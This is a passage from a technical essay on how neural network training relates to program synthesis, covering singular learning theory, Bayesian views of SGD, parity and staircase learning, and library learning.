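*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines the coefficient $\lambda$ through the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within $c$ of the minimum, which shrinks like $c^{\lambda}$ as $c$ goes to zero. After $n$ examples, weights whose average loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum still fit nearly as well as the best ones. Their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of this, $\lambda \log n$, is the second term of the formula.

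For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the loss is below $c$ when $|w| < \sqrt{c}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If $d$ weights each matter this way, $\lambda = d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$, and one whose loss grows like $w^4$ adds only 1/4. Solutions with such flat directions are called degenerate, and they have higher posterior probability because more of the nearby weight settings also fit the data. If two solutions have the same loss but their values of $\lambda$ differ by 5, then after 1,000 examples the more degenerate one is about $1{,}000^5$, or $10^{15}$, times as probable as the other.

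A better fit can outweigh this advantage. If the less degenerate solution has a loss lower by 0.05 per example, it overtakes the other at about 650 examples, where $0.05\,n = 5 \log n$. Marty and colleagues used description lengths to predict a similar switch between rules, but the penalty on their better rule was fixed, while this one grows slowly with the amount of data.

### Turing machines that misread their instructions

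The same theory applies to programs if they are treated as points in a continuous space. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that follows a table of instructions. For each combination of internal state and tape symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left, right or stay. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) replaces every entry in this table with a probability distribution, which the machine samples afresh each time it looks up the entry. An ordinary program is a point in this space where every probability is 0 or 1. The output probabilities change smoothly across the space, so a program has a loss and a learning coefficient just as a network does.

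A table entry that the machine never looks up can contain anything, so it is a flat direction. Short programs leave more of the table unused, and Clift and colleagues use this to relate the learning coefficient to Kolmogorov complexity. They also synthesised small machines by sampling from the posterior, including one that detects whether a string contains an A. They report that gradient descent has trouble finding solutions in spaces like this.

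Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, connect the learning coefficient to how a program works. Let $w_i$ be the probability of misreading entry $i$, and let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the output on input $x$ wrong. Close to a correct program, one can replace the loss with a polynomial that has the same geometry and starts with

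$$H(w) \approx \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

If errors in two entries always have the same effect, this expression depends only on the sum of their error probabilities, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Murfet and Troiani argue that typical Turing machines have many such dependencies, and that the pattern of dependencies reflects the program's internal structure.

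Error correction, for example, can reduce how much an instruction adds to the learning coefficient. In a simplified case, a program looks up an instruction three times and follows the majority. One misreading does no harm, so $g_i$ is zero. Two misreadings have a probability of about $3w^2$, so the loss grows like $w^4$ and the instruction adds 1/4 to the learning coefficient instead of 1/2. A program with such checks is longer than one without them, but it can still get more weight if the extra instructions add less to the learning coefficient than the checks remove, so the program with the lowest learning coefficient isn't necessarily the shortest.

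Two programs that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients, in which case the posterior gives more weight to one of them. The geometry around a solution might therefore help with the difficult problem of identifying which program a network contains, for example by distinguishing the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm. So far, though, the detailed correspondence covers only Turing machines with one particular kind of noise, and the geometry depends on how the programs are made continuous.

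### When the inputs change

The standard results of singular learning theory assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Bushnaq proves a bound without this assumption, for a learner with a uniform prior over a box of possible weights. Choose any setting $w^*$ in the box and any tolerance $\epsilon$. Consider all the settings whose predictions agree with those of $w^*$ on every possible input, to within $\epsilon$ bits of log-probability, and let $C$ be minus the base-2 logarithm of their share of the box. Then over $N$ predictions,

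$$\text{expected loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{expected loss of } w^* + C + N\epsilon .$$

The proof is the same as for Solomonoff's mixture, with volumes in place of program lengths. Suppose the settings that agree with $w^*$ to within 0.001 bits on each prediction take up $2^{-1000}$ of the box. Over 100,000 predictions, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than $w^*$ does, or about 0.01 bits per prediction. This bound holds even if the first half of the photographs were taken outdoors and the second half indoors.

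However, the bound applies only to the total loss, and the learner has to see the correct answer after each prediction. If the outdoor photographs revealed nothing about how to classify indoor ones, the learner could lose most of the 1,100 bits on the first indoor photographs. For a smaller example, suppose the true function in the three-bit problem is parity, and the learner has seen the four examples. The program learner gives parity a weight of 12/48, so it loses exactly two bits over the remaining four inputs, whatever their order. The network learner gives parity a weight of 0.9% and loses about seven bits. Both will end up with parity, but the network learner will make confident wrong predictions at first.

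The bound is useful only if good predictors take up a reasonable share of the box, which depends on the architecture. Bushnaq asks whether a network's prior is roughly equivalent to a prior over programs that run within limited time and memory. One direction of this equivalence seems plausible because a computer can simulate a network. The other direction would require every short program to have a large volume in weight space, which Bushnaq expects to fail for many architectures. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate a computer, but even for them a proof has been elusive because it is hard to stop the unused weights from interfering with the computation.

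### Does gradient descent sample from the posterior?

The theory so far describes an ideal Bayesian learner. It also describes ordinary training if gradient descent finds each function with about the probability that the posterior assigns to it.

In the small three-bit network, the match is exact because training leaves $b$ and $c$ at their starting values. If those values are drawn from the prior, a thousand runs would give OR about 860 times and parity about 9 times. The match depends on training only the output weights, which makes the problem linear.

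According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if the noise from its random batches were equally strong in every direction and at every point, and had the right overall size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) studies SGD with a constant step size, which keeps moving around near an optimum, and finds settings that make this movement approximate the posterior. That analysis covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, so it doesn't explain why training reaches one solution rather than a distant one.

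Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested directly whether SGD chooses among solutions as a Bayesian sampler would. They trained a network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using the same 10,000 images each time, and recorded how each trained network labelled 100 new images. They then drew a million samples from the posterior of an infinitely wide network, which has a convenient mathematical form. Of the $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible labellings, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the results under both methods. The probabilities that the two methods gave these labellings typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

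The agreement is less surprising than the figure of $10^{30}$ suggests. Both methods make fewer than two errors on average, so nearly all of their labellings differ from the correct one on just a few images. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent. So the result mainly shows that both methods tend to misclassify the same images, at similar rates. This is still evidence, and it held for several architectures, datasets and versions of SGD. But we can't infer much from it about cases where two very different rules fit the data.

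### Guessing until a network fits

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with drawing random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. This is feasible only for very small training sets, but there the guessed networks were about as accurate on new data as those trained by SGD. The architecture seemed to account for nearly all of the networks' ability to generalize. Teney and colleagues add that the result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions.

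Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, showed that the comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had drawn the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce confident outputs, so the loss is tiny once every label is right, and SGD then barely changes the network. On 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD with these starting weights averaged 83.6% on new images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing didn't benefit, because scaling a layer's weights up or down doesn't change which answer such a network gives. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and almost all of them improved. The typical network that fits the data is thus noticeably worse than the one SGD finds, at least with so few examples.

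They then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but width made little difference when the weights were guessed. Deeper networks did no better, and often worse, under both methods. If width helped by giving simple functions a larger share of the possible weight settings, guessed networks should have improved too. In these experiments, the volume of good solutions explains only why width does no harm, and the benefit comes from SGD. The results also give some support to the idea that training misses good solutions in small networks. The narrowest network generalised well when trained on 400 images, so suitable weights exist, but SGD didn't find them from smaller samples.

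### More data

Guessing becomes impractical with larger training sets, so Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a counting method from physics. Their networks have weights of only 1 or −1, so the number of possible settings is finite, though even the smallest network has $2^{75{,}958}$. The algorithm moves between settings by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a particular combination of training and test accuracy, it adds a penalty that makes that combination less likely to come up again. Once all combinations come up about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how many settings produce each one. The longest run took 645 hours.

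The table compares the most common error rate among perfectly fitting networks with the average for gradient descent, using the smallest network on handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of clothing (Fashion-MNIST):

| Error on new images | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, typical fitting network | 71.5% | 33.4% | 25.0% |
| Digits, gradient descent | 41.3% | 16.8% | 11.5% |
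| Clothing, typical fitting network | 68.3% | 37.9% | 32.7% |
| Clothing, gradient descent | 41.2% | 23.5% | 23.6% |

On digits, the gap falls from 30 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main influence as data accumulate. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a study on larger datasets, in which typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones or better.

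The conclusion depends on how one measures the gap. On digits, the typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as one trained by gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. For the two larger networks, the ratio also rises on digits and falls on clothing. The gap in percentage points must shrink as both methods approach perfect accuracy, so extrapolating from these figures to large datasets would be risky.

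*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data generalise, given enough data and a small network that explains it. Suppose the small network has $d$ layers of $w$ units, and the large one has $D$ layers of $W$ units. The small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways, because the extra units can compute almost anything as long as the weights from them to the original units are close to zero. This constrains roughly $wWD$ weights and leaves most of the large network's roughly $W^2D$ weights free. With $n$ training examples, the error rate of a random fitting network is then, with high probability, at most of order $wdWD/n$, ignoring logarithms. If $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the numerator is 300,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. Earlier proofs for deep networks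 required weights from a finite set of values, while this one allows continuous weights and some wrong labels. It shows that good generalisation doesn't require a clever optimiser, but it doesn't show that SGD behaves like a random draw.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strict claim, that training samples from the posterior, is probably false. Near a minimum, gradient descent shrinks distances along steep directions exponentially faster than along flat ones, which gives the wrong distribution even in a simple quadratic example. They defend a weaker claim, that the probability of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's volume. They trained one image classifier normally and another with an added reward for failing on certain held-out images. The second fitted its training data but generalised worse, and its region had a smaller estimated volume. This supports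 the link between volume and generalisation, but it doesn't test whether SGD favours regions by volume, because the researchers deliberately pushed the second network into its region.

### What the theory leaves open

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse denies that the theory explains why networks generalise. Skalse's counterexample, a learner that fits polynomials of degree 4 using 15 parameters, has more parameters than it needs and satisfies the theory's assumptions, but nobody would expect it to generalise as neural networks do. Skalse thinks the thing to explain is the map from parameters to functions, which the theory takes as given. Patrick Foré replied that studying this map also counts as learning theory for singular models, so they disagree partly about what "singular learning theory" covers.

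The small three-bit network supports Skalse's point. Its loss on the four examples depends only on $a$, so OR and parity both have a learning coefficient of 1/2 and the same free energy under the formula. Yet OR has almost 100 times the weight of parity. The difference comes from a constant term that the formula drops because it doesn't grow with $n$. With more varied data this term would eventually stop mattering, but when several rules fit the examples, it determines the prediction. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises the related worry that in networks with many weights, the approximation can be very far off at any realistic amount of data.

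Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion with Bushnaq and Kaarel Hänni. Even a perfect account of the posterior would leave out whether gradient descent can reach the solutions with the most weight. Parity of an unknown subset of the inputs has a compact solution, but gradient descent cannot identify the subset gradually. Vaintrob argues that training favors efficient solutions only locally, among small changes to the network's current computation. A network can therefore learn a compact solution only if a series of such changes leads to it from a random start.

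## Enumerating programs and descending a loss

A synthesiser that tries programs in turn doesn't need a series of small changes that leads to a solution, as gradient descent does. It will eventually reach every program in its language, though this may take too long to be practical. As a result, some problems that are easy for one kind of search are very hard for the other.

### Building programs from the bottom up

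Many synthesisers assemble large programs from small ones. In the three-bit problem, such a synthesiser starts with the one-node programs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. It applies NOT to each to get the two-node programs, then combines pairs of variables to get three-node programs, and so on. The number of programs grows quickly with size. If programs that differ only in the order of an operation's inputs count separately, the grammar allows 771 programs of up to five nodes and 18,633 of exactly seven.

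To limit this growth, the synthesiser runs each new program on the example inputs and discards it if a stored program already gives the same outputs. This pruning by observational equivalence is safe when any program that fits the examples will do, because swapping one part of a program for another that behaves the same on the examples can't change the whole program's outputs on them.

Suppose the synthesiser tries the operations in the order NOT, AND, OR, XOR. If we write the outputs on 000, 100, 010 and 001 in a row, it is looking for a program that gives 0111:

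| Nodes | Programs kept | Their outputs on the four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| 2 | NOT $x_1$, NOT $x_2$, NOT $x_3$ | 1011, 1101, 1110 |
| 3 | $x_1$ AND $x_2$, $x_1$ OR $x_2$, $x_1$ OR $x_3$, $x_2$ OR $x_3$ | 0000, 0110, 0101, 0011 |
| 4 | NOT applied to each program in the row above | 1111, 1001, 1010, 1100 |
| 5 | $x_1$ OR ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) | 0111 |

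The search finds three-way OR after building fewer than 200 programs. Only 16 patterns of four outputs exist, so it would never store more than 16 programs.

XOR doesn't appear in the table because $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ both give 0110 on the examples, and the synthesiser built the OR version first. If its code listed XOR before OR, it would keep the XOR versions instead, and the first program to fit would be parity. With the same grammar, examples and preference for small programs, that order determines the predictions for 110, 101 and 011, though the designer may have thought of it as a detail of the code.

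Pruning also has to start again when the examples change. If the user adds that 110 gives 0, then $x_1$ OR $x_2$ and $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ no longer give the same outputs on all the examples, and the synthesiser needs the second program, which it had discarded. With OR still listed first, it now returns ($x_1$ XOR $x_2$) OR $x_3$, which is neither three-way OR nor parity.

Whether the small network for the three-bit problem learned OR or parity depended on its starting weights, just as which of the two this synthesiser returns depends on the order of operations.

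### Slow programs and constraint solvers

Trying programs in order of size works only if each one finishes. In a language with loops, some programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance. Leonid Levin published a solution in 1973, which is to run all the programs side by side and give the shorter ones more time. The search proceeds in phases, and in phase $k$ every program of $\ell \le k$ bits runs for

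$$2^{k-\ell} = 2^k \cdot 2^{-\ell}$$

steps. Each program therefore gets a share of the time in proportion to its weight under Solomonoff's prior. These weights add up to at most 1, so phase $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps.

If a program of $\ell$ bits solves the problem in $t$ steps, including the time to check the answer, Levin search finds it by phase $\ell + \log_2 t$, rounded up. The whole search takes fewer than $4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps is found by phase 20, after at most about two million steps. A longer, 15-bit program that needs only ten steps would be found one phase earlier. Levin search ranks programs by length plus the logarithm of running time, so halving a program's running time offsets one extra bit of length.

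For any problem, Levin search is slower than the best program by at most a constant factor, but that factor is about $2^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, it is about $10^{30}$.

Constraint solvers can rule out many programs at once instead of trying each one. The engineer writes a template with gaps, such as ($x_i$ ∘ $x_j$) • $x_k$, and each example becomes an equation that the contents of the gaps must satisfy. With AND, OR and XOR available for both operations, this template covers 243 programs. Every program with AND as the outer operation • gets at least one example wrong. A modern solver can record why its first attempts with AND there fail, and so rule out all 81 such programs. The order in which the solver fills the gaps determines which of the remaining solutions it returns, so it has a hidden preference too.

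### The same programs for both methods

TERPRET let Gaunt and colleagues compare gradient descent and constraint solvers on the same programs, which, as far as they knew in 2016, nobody had done. In TERPRET, a researcher writes an interpreter with unknown entries, for example a rule table for a simple machine that writes a new bit depending on the previous two. The table has four entries, so there are 16 possible programs. A constraint solver treats each entry as a blank to fill with 0 or 1. For gradient descent, each entry becomes a probability of writing 1, and training adjusts these probabilities to make the correct outputs more likely. If training succeeds, every probability ends near 0 or 1, and the researcher can read off an ordinary program.

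The results favoured the solvers. In this selection from their benchmark, the first solver is Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, and the second is SKETCH, which Solar-Lezama developed for program synthesis:

| Task | Possible programs | Successful runs of plain gradient descent | Z3 | SKETCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert a string (Turing machine) | $10^4$ | 100% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Put a zero in front (Turing machine) | $10^9$ | 60% | 0.9 s | 2.6 s |
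| Subtract one in binary (Turing machine) | $10^9$ | 5% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Full adder (circuit) | $10^{13}$ | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Two-bit adder (circuit) | $10^{22}$ | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
| Subtract one (assembly language) | $10^{20}$ | 0% | None in 4 hours | 69 s |

For binary subtraction, a run of gradient descent took 163 seconds and one run in 20 succeeded, so finding a program would take nearly an hour on average. The best of the 120 settings tried raised the success rate to 25%. SKETCH was the only method to solve all twelve tasks in the full benchmark.

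Whether gradient descent succeeds depends more on the shape of the loss between the starting point and the solution than on the number of possible programs. Putting a zero in front and subtracting one both have about a billion candidates, but gradient descent succeeded twelve times as often on the first task. Gaunt and colleagues studied the effect of the loss's shape with a simpler problem, recovering a string of bits from the parity of each pair of neighbours. Plain gradient descent succeeded in every run for strings of 4 bits, 53% of runs for 8 bits, 14% for 16 and none for 32. With good settings, the success rate was 80% at 64 bits, but nothing worked at 128.

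A person can solve this puzzle by guessing the first bit and working out the others in turn. Gradient descent struggles with it. Suppose the parities require every pair of neighbours to be equal. If the left half of the string settles on zeros and the right half on ones, only the pair in the middle is wrong. Changing one bit there moves the mismatch along one place, and correcting it means changing half the string. The number of such traps grows exponentially with the length of the string.

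### Newer hybrids

The 2016 experiments tested gradient descent in human-designed languages. Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, instead trained a system to develop its own language suited to gradient search. One network predicts a program from the examples, as a sequence of symbols from a learned vocabulary. A second network, the interpreter, executes the program one symbol at a time. For a new task, the system keeps the interpreter fixed and improves the predicted program by gradient descent, treating each symbol as a set of probabilities.

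In one test, the training tasks shifted a sequence by one to five places and the new tasks shifted it by six to ten. The system's first guesses were never right on the new tasks, but with gradient search it reached 99% accuracy. On tasks that combined two operations it had only seen separately, the search raised accuracy from 17% to 91%. The learned language was partly readable. Symbol 231 shifted the sequence by one place and symbol 476 by two, and for a shift of eight the search found a solution that used 231 four times and 476 twice. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the discrete symbols or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on new tasks fell to between 1% and 5%.

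So gradient descent can search for programs well when training has shaped the language for it. But these programs are much easier than the harder ones in the 2016 benchmark. The language has no branches, and its operations can't take a number as an argument, so shifting by eight requires repeating an operation.

In *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, Elser and Lal (2026) instead trained networks with a constraint method. Each unit outputs 1 or −1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum, which must be well away from zero. This margin pushes each unit towards using only a few inputs, so that it acts as a simple logic gate. The algorithm first treats each unit separately for each example and finds the smallest change that makes the unit consistent with its own inputs and output. It then finds the smallest change that makes each unit's output match what the next layer receives and makes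 all examples share the same weights. Repeating these two steps in a suitable combination can escape states where simply alternating between them would get stuck.

They generated data from random five-layer circuits with 32 inputs and 32 outputs. They estimated that 132 to 176 examples contain enough information to identify such a circuit. With 256 examples, the constraint method was approaching perfect accuracy on new inputs, while ordinary networks trained by gradient descent showed no sign of doing so.

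Unlike the 2016 comparison, this one changed both the language and the search method. The networks trained by gradient descent had ordinary units that weren't constrained to behave like logic gates. This difference matters because gradient descent learned the exact rule for another task from 96 examples once Elser and Lal added a penalty favouring few connections. That task was one step of rule 30, a simple but chaotic cellular automaton. The same penalty didn't help with the random circuits, and with two steps of rule 30, gradient descent had trouble fitting even the training data.

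### No credit for being nearly right

A parity function hidden among irrelevant inputs allows a sharper comparison of the two kinds of search. Suppose each input has 50 random bits, and the label is the parity of three of them. The learner has to find out which three. A synthesiser can try all 19,600 possibilities. A wrong candidate agrees with each random example half the time, so after 30 examples the chance that any wrong candidate still fits them all is about 1 in 55,000.

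Linear algebra is faster still when many bits matter. Let $h_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation

$$h_1 x_1 + h_2 x_2 + \dots + h_{50} x_{50} = y \pmod 2,$$

and slightly more than 50 random examples are usually enough to solve for all the $h_i$ by elimination. This takes no longer when 25 bits matter, although there are then about $10^{14}$ candidates. However, elimination fails if even a few labels are wrong. Researchers believe that with wrong labels every method needs a number of steps that grows like a power of $n$, the number of bits, with an exponent proportional to $k$, the number that matter.

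Gradient descent has this difficulty even when all the labels are right. A learner that has found two of the three bits and uses their parity is right exactly half the time, the same as one that has found none, so its accuracy doesn't indicate how to improve the guess. Methods that learn only from slightly noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent roughly does, need a number of steps that grows like a power of $n$ with an exponent proportional to $k$.

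*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found that networks learn such parities anyway, with close to this minimum amount of computation. The researchers tried 15 kinds of network on parities of two to four bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable step size, at least a fifth of the runs for each combination of network and parity succeeded within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed at the level of guessing for most of training and then dropped suddenly.

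Training does not appear to find the answer by random search, although the flat stretch suggests it. Random guessing would have succeeded almost at once in some of the million runs, but no run did. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

What happens instead is easiest to see in a single unit. Write the bits as 1 and −1, so that parity is a product, and start with every weight equal to 1. The gradient for weight $i$ then depends on the average of

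$$(\text{label}) \times x_i \times [\text{1 if the sum of the inputs is positive, otherwise 0}].$$

If bit $i$ is one of the $k$ bits that determine the label, multiplying the label by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. Otherwise, it leaves a product of $k+1$ bits. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with products of few bits than with products of many, so the weights on the $k$ bits get larger updates.

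With 51 inputs and $k=2$, the average has magnitude 0.056 for the two bits that count and 0.001 for the others. With $k=4$, it is only 0.001 even for the bits that count. Detecting an average 49 times smaller takes about 2,400 times as many examples, which is why larger parities are so much harder to learn.

Partial solutions therefore don't have to lower the loss visibly. Gradient descent can follow a very slight slope for a long time, as long as the slope stands out from the noise. Barak and colleagues found that the weights moved steadily towards the solution while the loss looked flat. But this only makes the search about as fast as trying every small set of bits. The network doesn't learn to use elimination, which would solve the problem almost immediately.

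*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) measured how many input bits current networks can handle when learning parities that depend on half of them. Given 80,000 examples, a plain feed-forward network reliably learned parities on inputs of up to 22 bits. A computer can check all 705,432 candidates for 22 bits in moments, using a few dozen examples.

In 10,000 training steps, Paren's transformers did best with 8,000 examples, which they saw many times. With new examples at every step, they failed on anything above 10 bits. For 18 bits, a transformer with 8,000 examples reached 76% accuracy on new inputs, while one with 80,000 couldn't fit its training data. Allowing more steps for larger datasets mostly reversed this pattern, but more varied data still slowed training in the hardest cases. Extra examples don't harm an enumerative search like this, because they only help it reject wrong candidates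 sooner.

A network that finds the parity generalises very well. Both kinds of network learned 16-bit cases perfectly from 8,000 of the 65,536 possible inputs, although memorising those 8,000 would also have brought the loss to zero. Networks can therefore learn parity instead of a lookup table, even though parity is as hard as possible to reach by small improvements.

### Staircases

The picture changes if the target contains easier parts. With bits again written as 1 and −1, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared the product of ten bits with the sum

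$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}.$$

They call this a staircase function. They trained the same five-layer network on each target, with 20 irrelevant bits added to the input. The network learned the staircase almost exactly, including the final product of ten bits, but it learned nothing when that product was the whole target.

The first term is easy for gradient descent to learn because a single bit correlates strongly with the target. Once the network computes $x_1$, it needs only one more bit to compute $x_1x_2$, which also lowers the loss. Measurements during training showed that the terms appeared in order from shortest to longest.

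The staircase should be much harder than the product to find for a synthesiser that tries short programs first, although it is much easier for the network. The product of ten bits takes 19 nodes, counting bits and multiplications, while the staircase takes 37, even when written compactly as $x_1(1 + x_2(1 + x_3(\dots)))$. There are also more staircases to search through. Ten bits can be chosen out of 30 for the product in about 30 million ways, and there are 3.6 million times as many staircases because the order of the bits matters as well.

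Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, propose a measure of this difficulty that they call the leap. Suppose a learner picks up the terms of a function one after another, in the best possible order. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that it ever has to add at once. It is 1 for a staircase, 3 for $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$, and 10 for a product of ten bits on its own. Their conjecture is that for $d$ inputs, of which only a few matter, training time grows roughly like

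$$d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)} .$$

They proved a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, under some technical assumptions about how SGD runs. Ignoring constants, with 30 inputs the formula gives 900 for a staircase and about $6 \times 10^{14}$ for a lone product of ten inputs.

Extra supervision can also give a learner a staircase. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that learns parity with the correct intermediate results as training targets. Each intermediate result combines two earlier values, and a single gradient step that uses only the signs of the gradient is then enough to pick out the right pair for every result.

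In some cases, learning a staircase closely resembles bottom-up enumeration. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies functions whose long products are made of shorter products that also appear in the function. One example with 1,024 inputs contains the products of neighbouring pairs, then of groups of four, then of eight, up to the product of all 1,024. The network learns one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies a few of the products found so far, tests whether each result is part of the function, drops those that aren't, and removes duplicates. There are $2^{1024}$ possible products, but if each layer multiplies at most two earlier results, no layer has to test more than about two million.

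Bottom-up enumeration discards a program only if it duplicates another. In the three-bit problem, it therefore keeps $x_1$ AND $x_2$, even though that piece outputs 0 on every example. The network keeps only pieces that already help to predict the target. This saves a lot of work when every useful piece helps by itself, but it fails completely when the target is a single parity, because no smaller piece helps to predict it.

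The training method in this proof adjusts one layer at a time and isn't ordinary SGD. Ordinary training may be less restricted. Barak and colleagues give an example where a deep network learns a parity almost perfectly when all its layers train together, but does no better than guessing when they train one after another.

### The order in which networks learn

A synthesiser that tries the shortest programs first follows the same order for every task, and the examples only determine when it stops. The order in which a neural network learns parts of a target function depends on the target, because training picks up whatever reduces the loss fastest at the time. The two orders agree on a staircase function, because each term is slightly longer than the one before.

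They differ on many other tasks. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained by SGD first learn something close to a linear function and, as Paren summarises the result, retain it until the end of training. A linear rule for 50 inputs may need 50 different coefficients, which take hundreds of bits to write down even to modest precision. Specifying which three of the 50 inputs a parity uses takes about 14 bits. Yet a network would usually learn the linear rule early and the parity late, if at all.

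Grokking is a clearer example of a network finding a longer solution before a shorter one. A network trained on modular addition memorises its training sums thousands of passes before it generalises, although a program for modular addition is much shorter than a table of those sums. Given the same data, a synthesiser that tries the shortest programs first would find the addition program and stop before it reached the table. The network can build the table gradually because each memorised sum lowers the loss by itself.

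The measured order therefore gives little support to the idea that training tries simple programs before complex ones, if "simple" means short. It fits better with a search that starts from functions that are easy to reach from random weights and extends them in steps that immediately reduce the loss. A function's degree is often a good guide to these steps, which may be part of why trained networks tend to end up with functions of low degree. But the order in which a network learns functions doesn't always predict which one it ends up with. In grokking, for example, weight decay removes what the network learned first.

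### The search problem

People who think deep learning finds programs still have to explain how training does so with a practical amount of compute. They call this the search problem. Training must exploit some structure that Levin search doesn't, and it has to favour simple programs even though each step uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights.

Their proposed answer starts from the convexity of the usual losses in the network's outputs. Moving the outputs in a straight line towards those of a better function never raises the loss above its starting value, and if that function fits the data perfectly, the loss falls along the whole line. Any obstacle must then come from the map from weights to functions, which determines whether small changes to the weights can move the outputs in that direction.

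Parity illustrates this. A network that outputs zero on every input has an average squared error of 1. If it output a tenth of the correct parity, the error would be $0.9^2 = 0.81$. This better function is close to the zero function, but when the parity is over many bits, no small change to randomly chosen weights produces it.

The conjecture is that this map places related programs near one another. Fairly direct paths through the weights would connect programs that share parts, and simpler programs would lie on the way to more complex ones. Training could then build a program by extending what the network has already learned, without searching through all the alternatives. This would explain why training is fast, why it somewhat favors simple programs, and why networks often learn in stages.

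Staircase functions are good evidence that such paths exist in some cases, because a network that computes $x_1x_2$ can easily extend it to $x_1x_2x_3$. The lone product $x_1x_2x_3$ shows that a path isn't enough. A network learning only this product could make the same extension, but computing $x_1x_2$ doesn't lower the loss on that target, so nothing pushes training toward that first step. If the conjecture is to explain why deep learning works, the tasks people care about must also resemble staircases, with parts that lower the loss before the whole is learned.

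The conjecture is too vague to refute, because nobody has defined the distance between two programs. One could still test a simple case by training one network on $x_1x_2$ and another on $x_4x_5$, then continuing to train both on $x_1x_2x_3$. Neither starting function is correlated with the new target, so the outputs alone give neither network an advantage. If shared parts create short paths, the first network should learn the target much faster.

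A third network, trained first on $x_1 + x_2$, would make the result easier to interpret because it would have located $x_1$ and $x_2$ without computing their product. If it then learned $x_1x_2x_3$ as quickly as the network that started from $x_1x_2$, the benefit would come from having located the inputs, and the result would no longer support the conjecture about shared program parts. The leap measure gives some reason to expect this outcome, since it counts only new inputs, not how earlier terms combined the old ones.

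## Library learning and the reuse of network components

In library learning, a synthesiser that has solved some problems looks for fragments that several solutions share and adds them to its grammar as new operations. Later programs that need those fragments become shorter and easier to find. A trained network may also use one component for many tasks, as many programs can use one subroutine, although it has no list of operations to extend.

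### When a new operation pays for itself

Defining a new operation is worthwhile only if it shortens the programs by more than the length of its definition. In the grammar with AND, OR and NOT, writing the XOR of two variables takes eight nodes. With XOR as an operation it takes three, so each use saves five nodes. The definition takes eight, so using XOR once adds three nodes overall, and using it twice saves two. The saving grows when the inputs are longer expressions, because XOR written out in full contains each input twice, while a call contains it only once. A program for three-bit parity shrinks from 22 nodes to five, which more than makes up for the eight-node definition even if no other program uses XOR.

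Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, apply this accounting to any fragment $A$ in a collection of programs:

$$U(A) = \text{size of the programs} - \text{size after rewriting them with } A - \text{size}(A).$$

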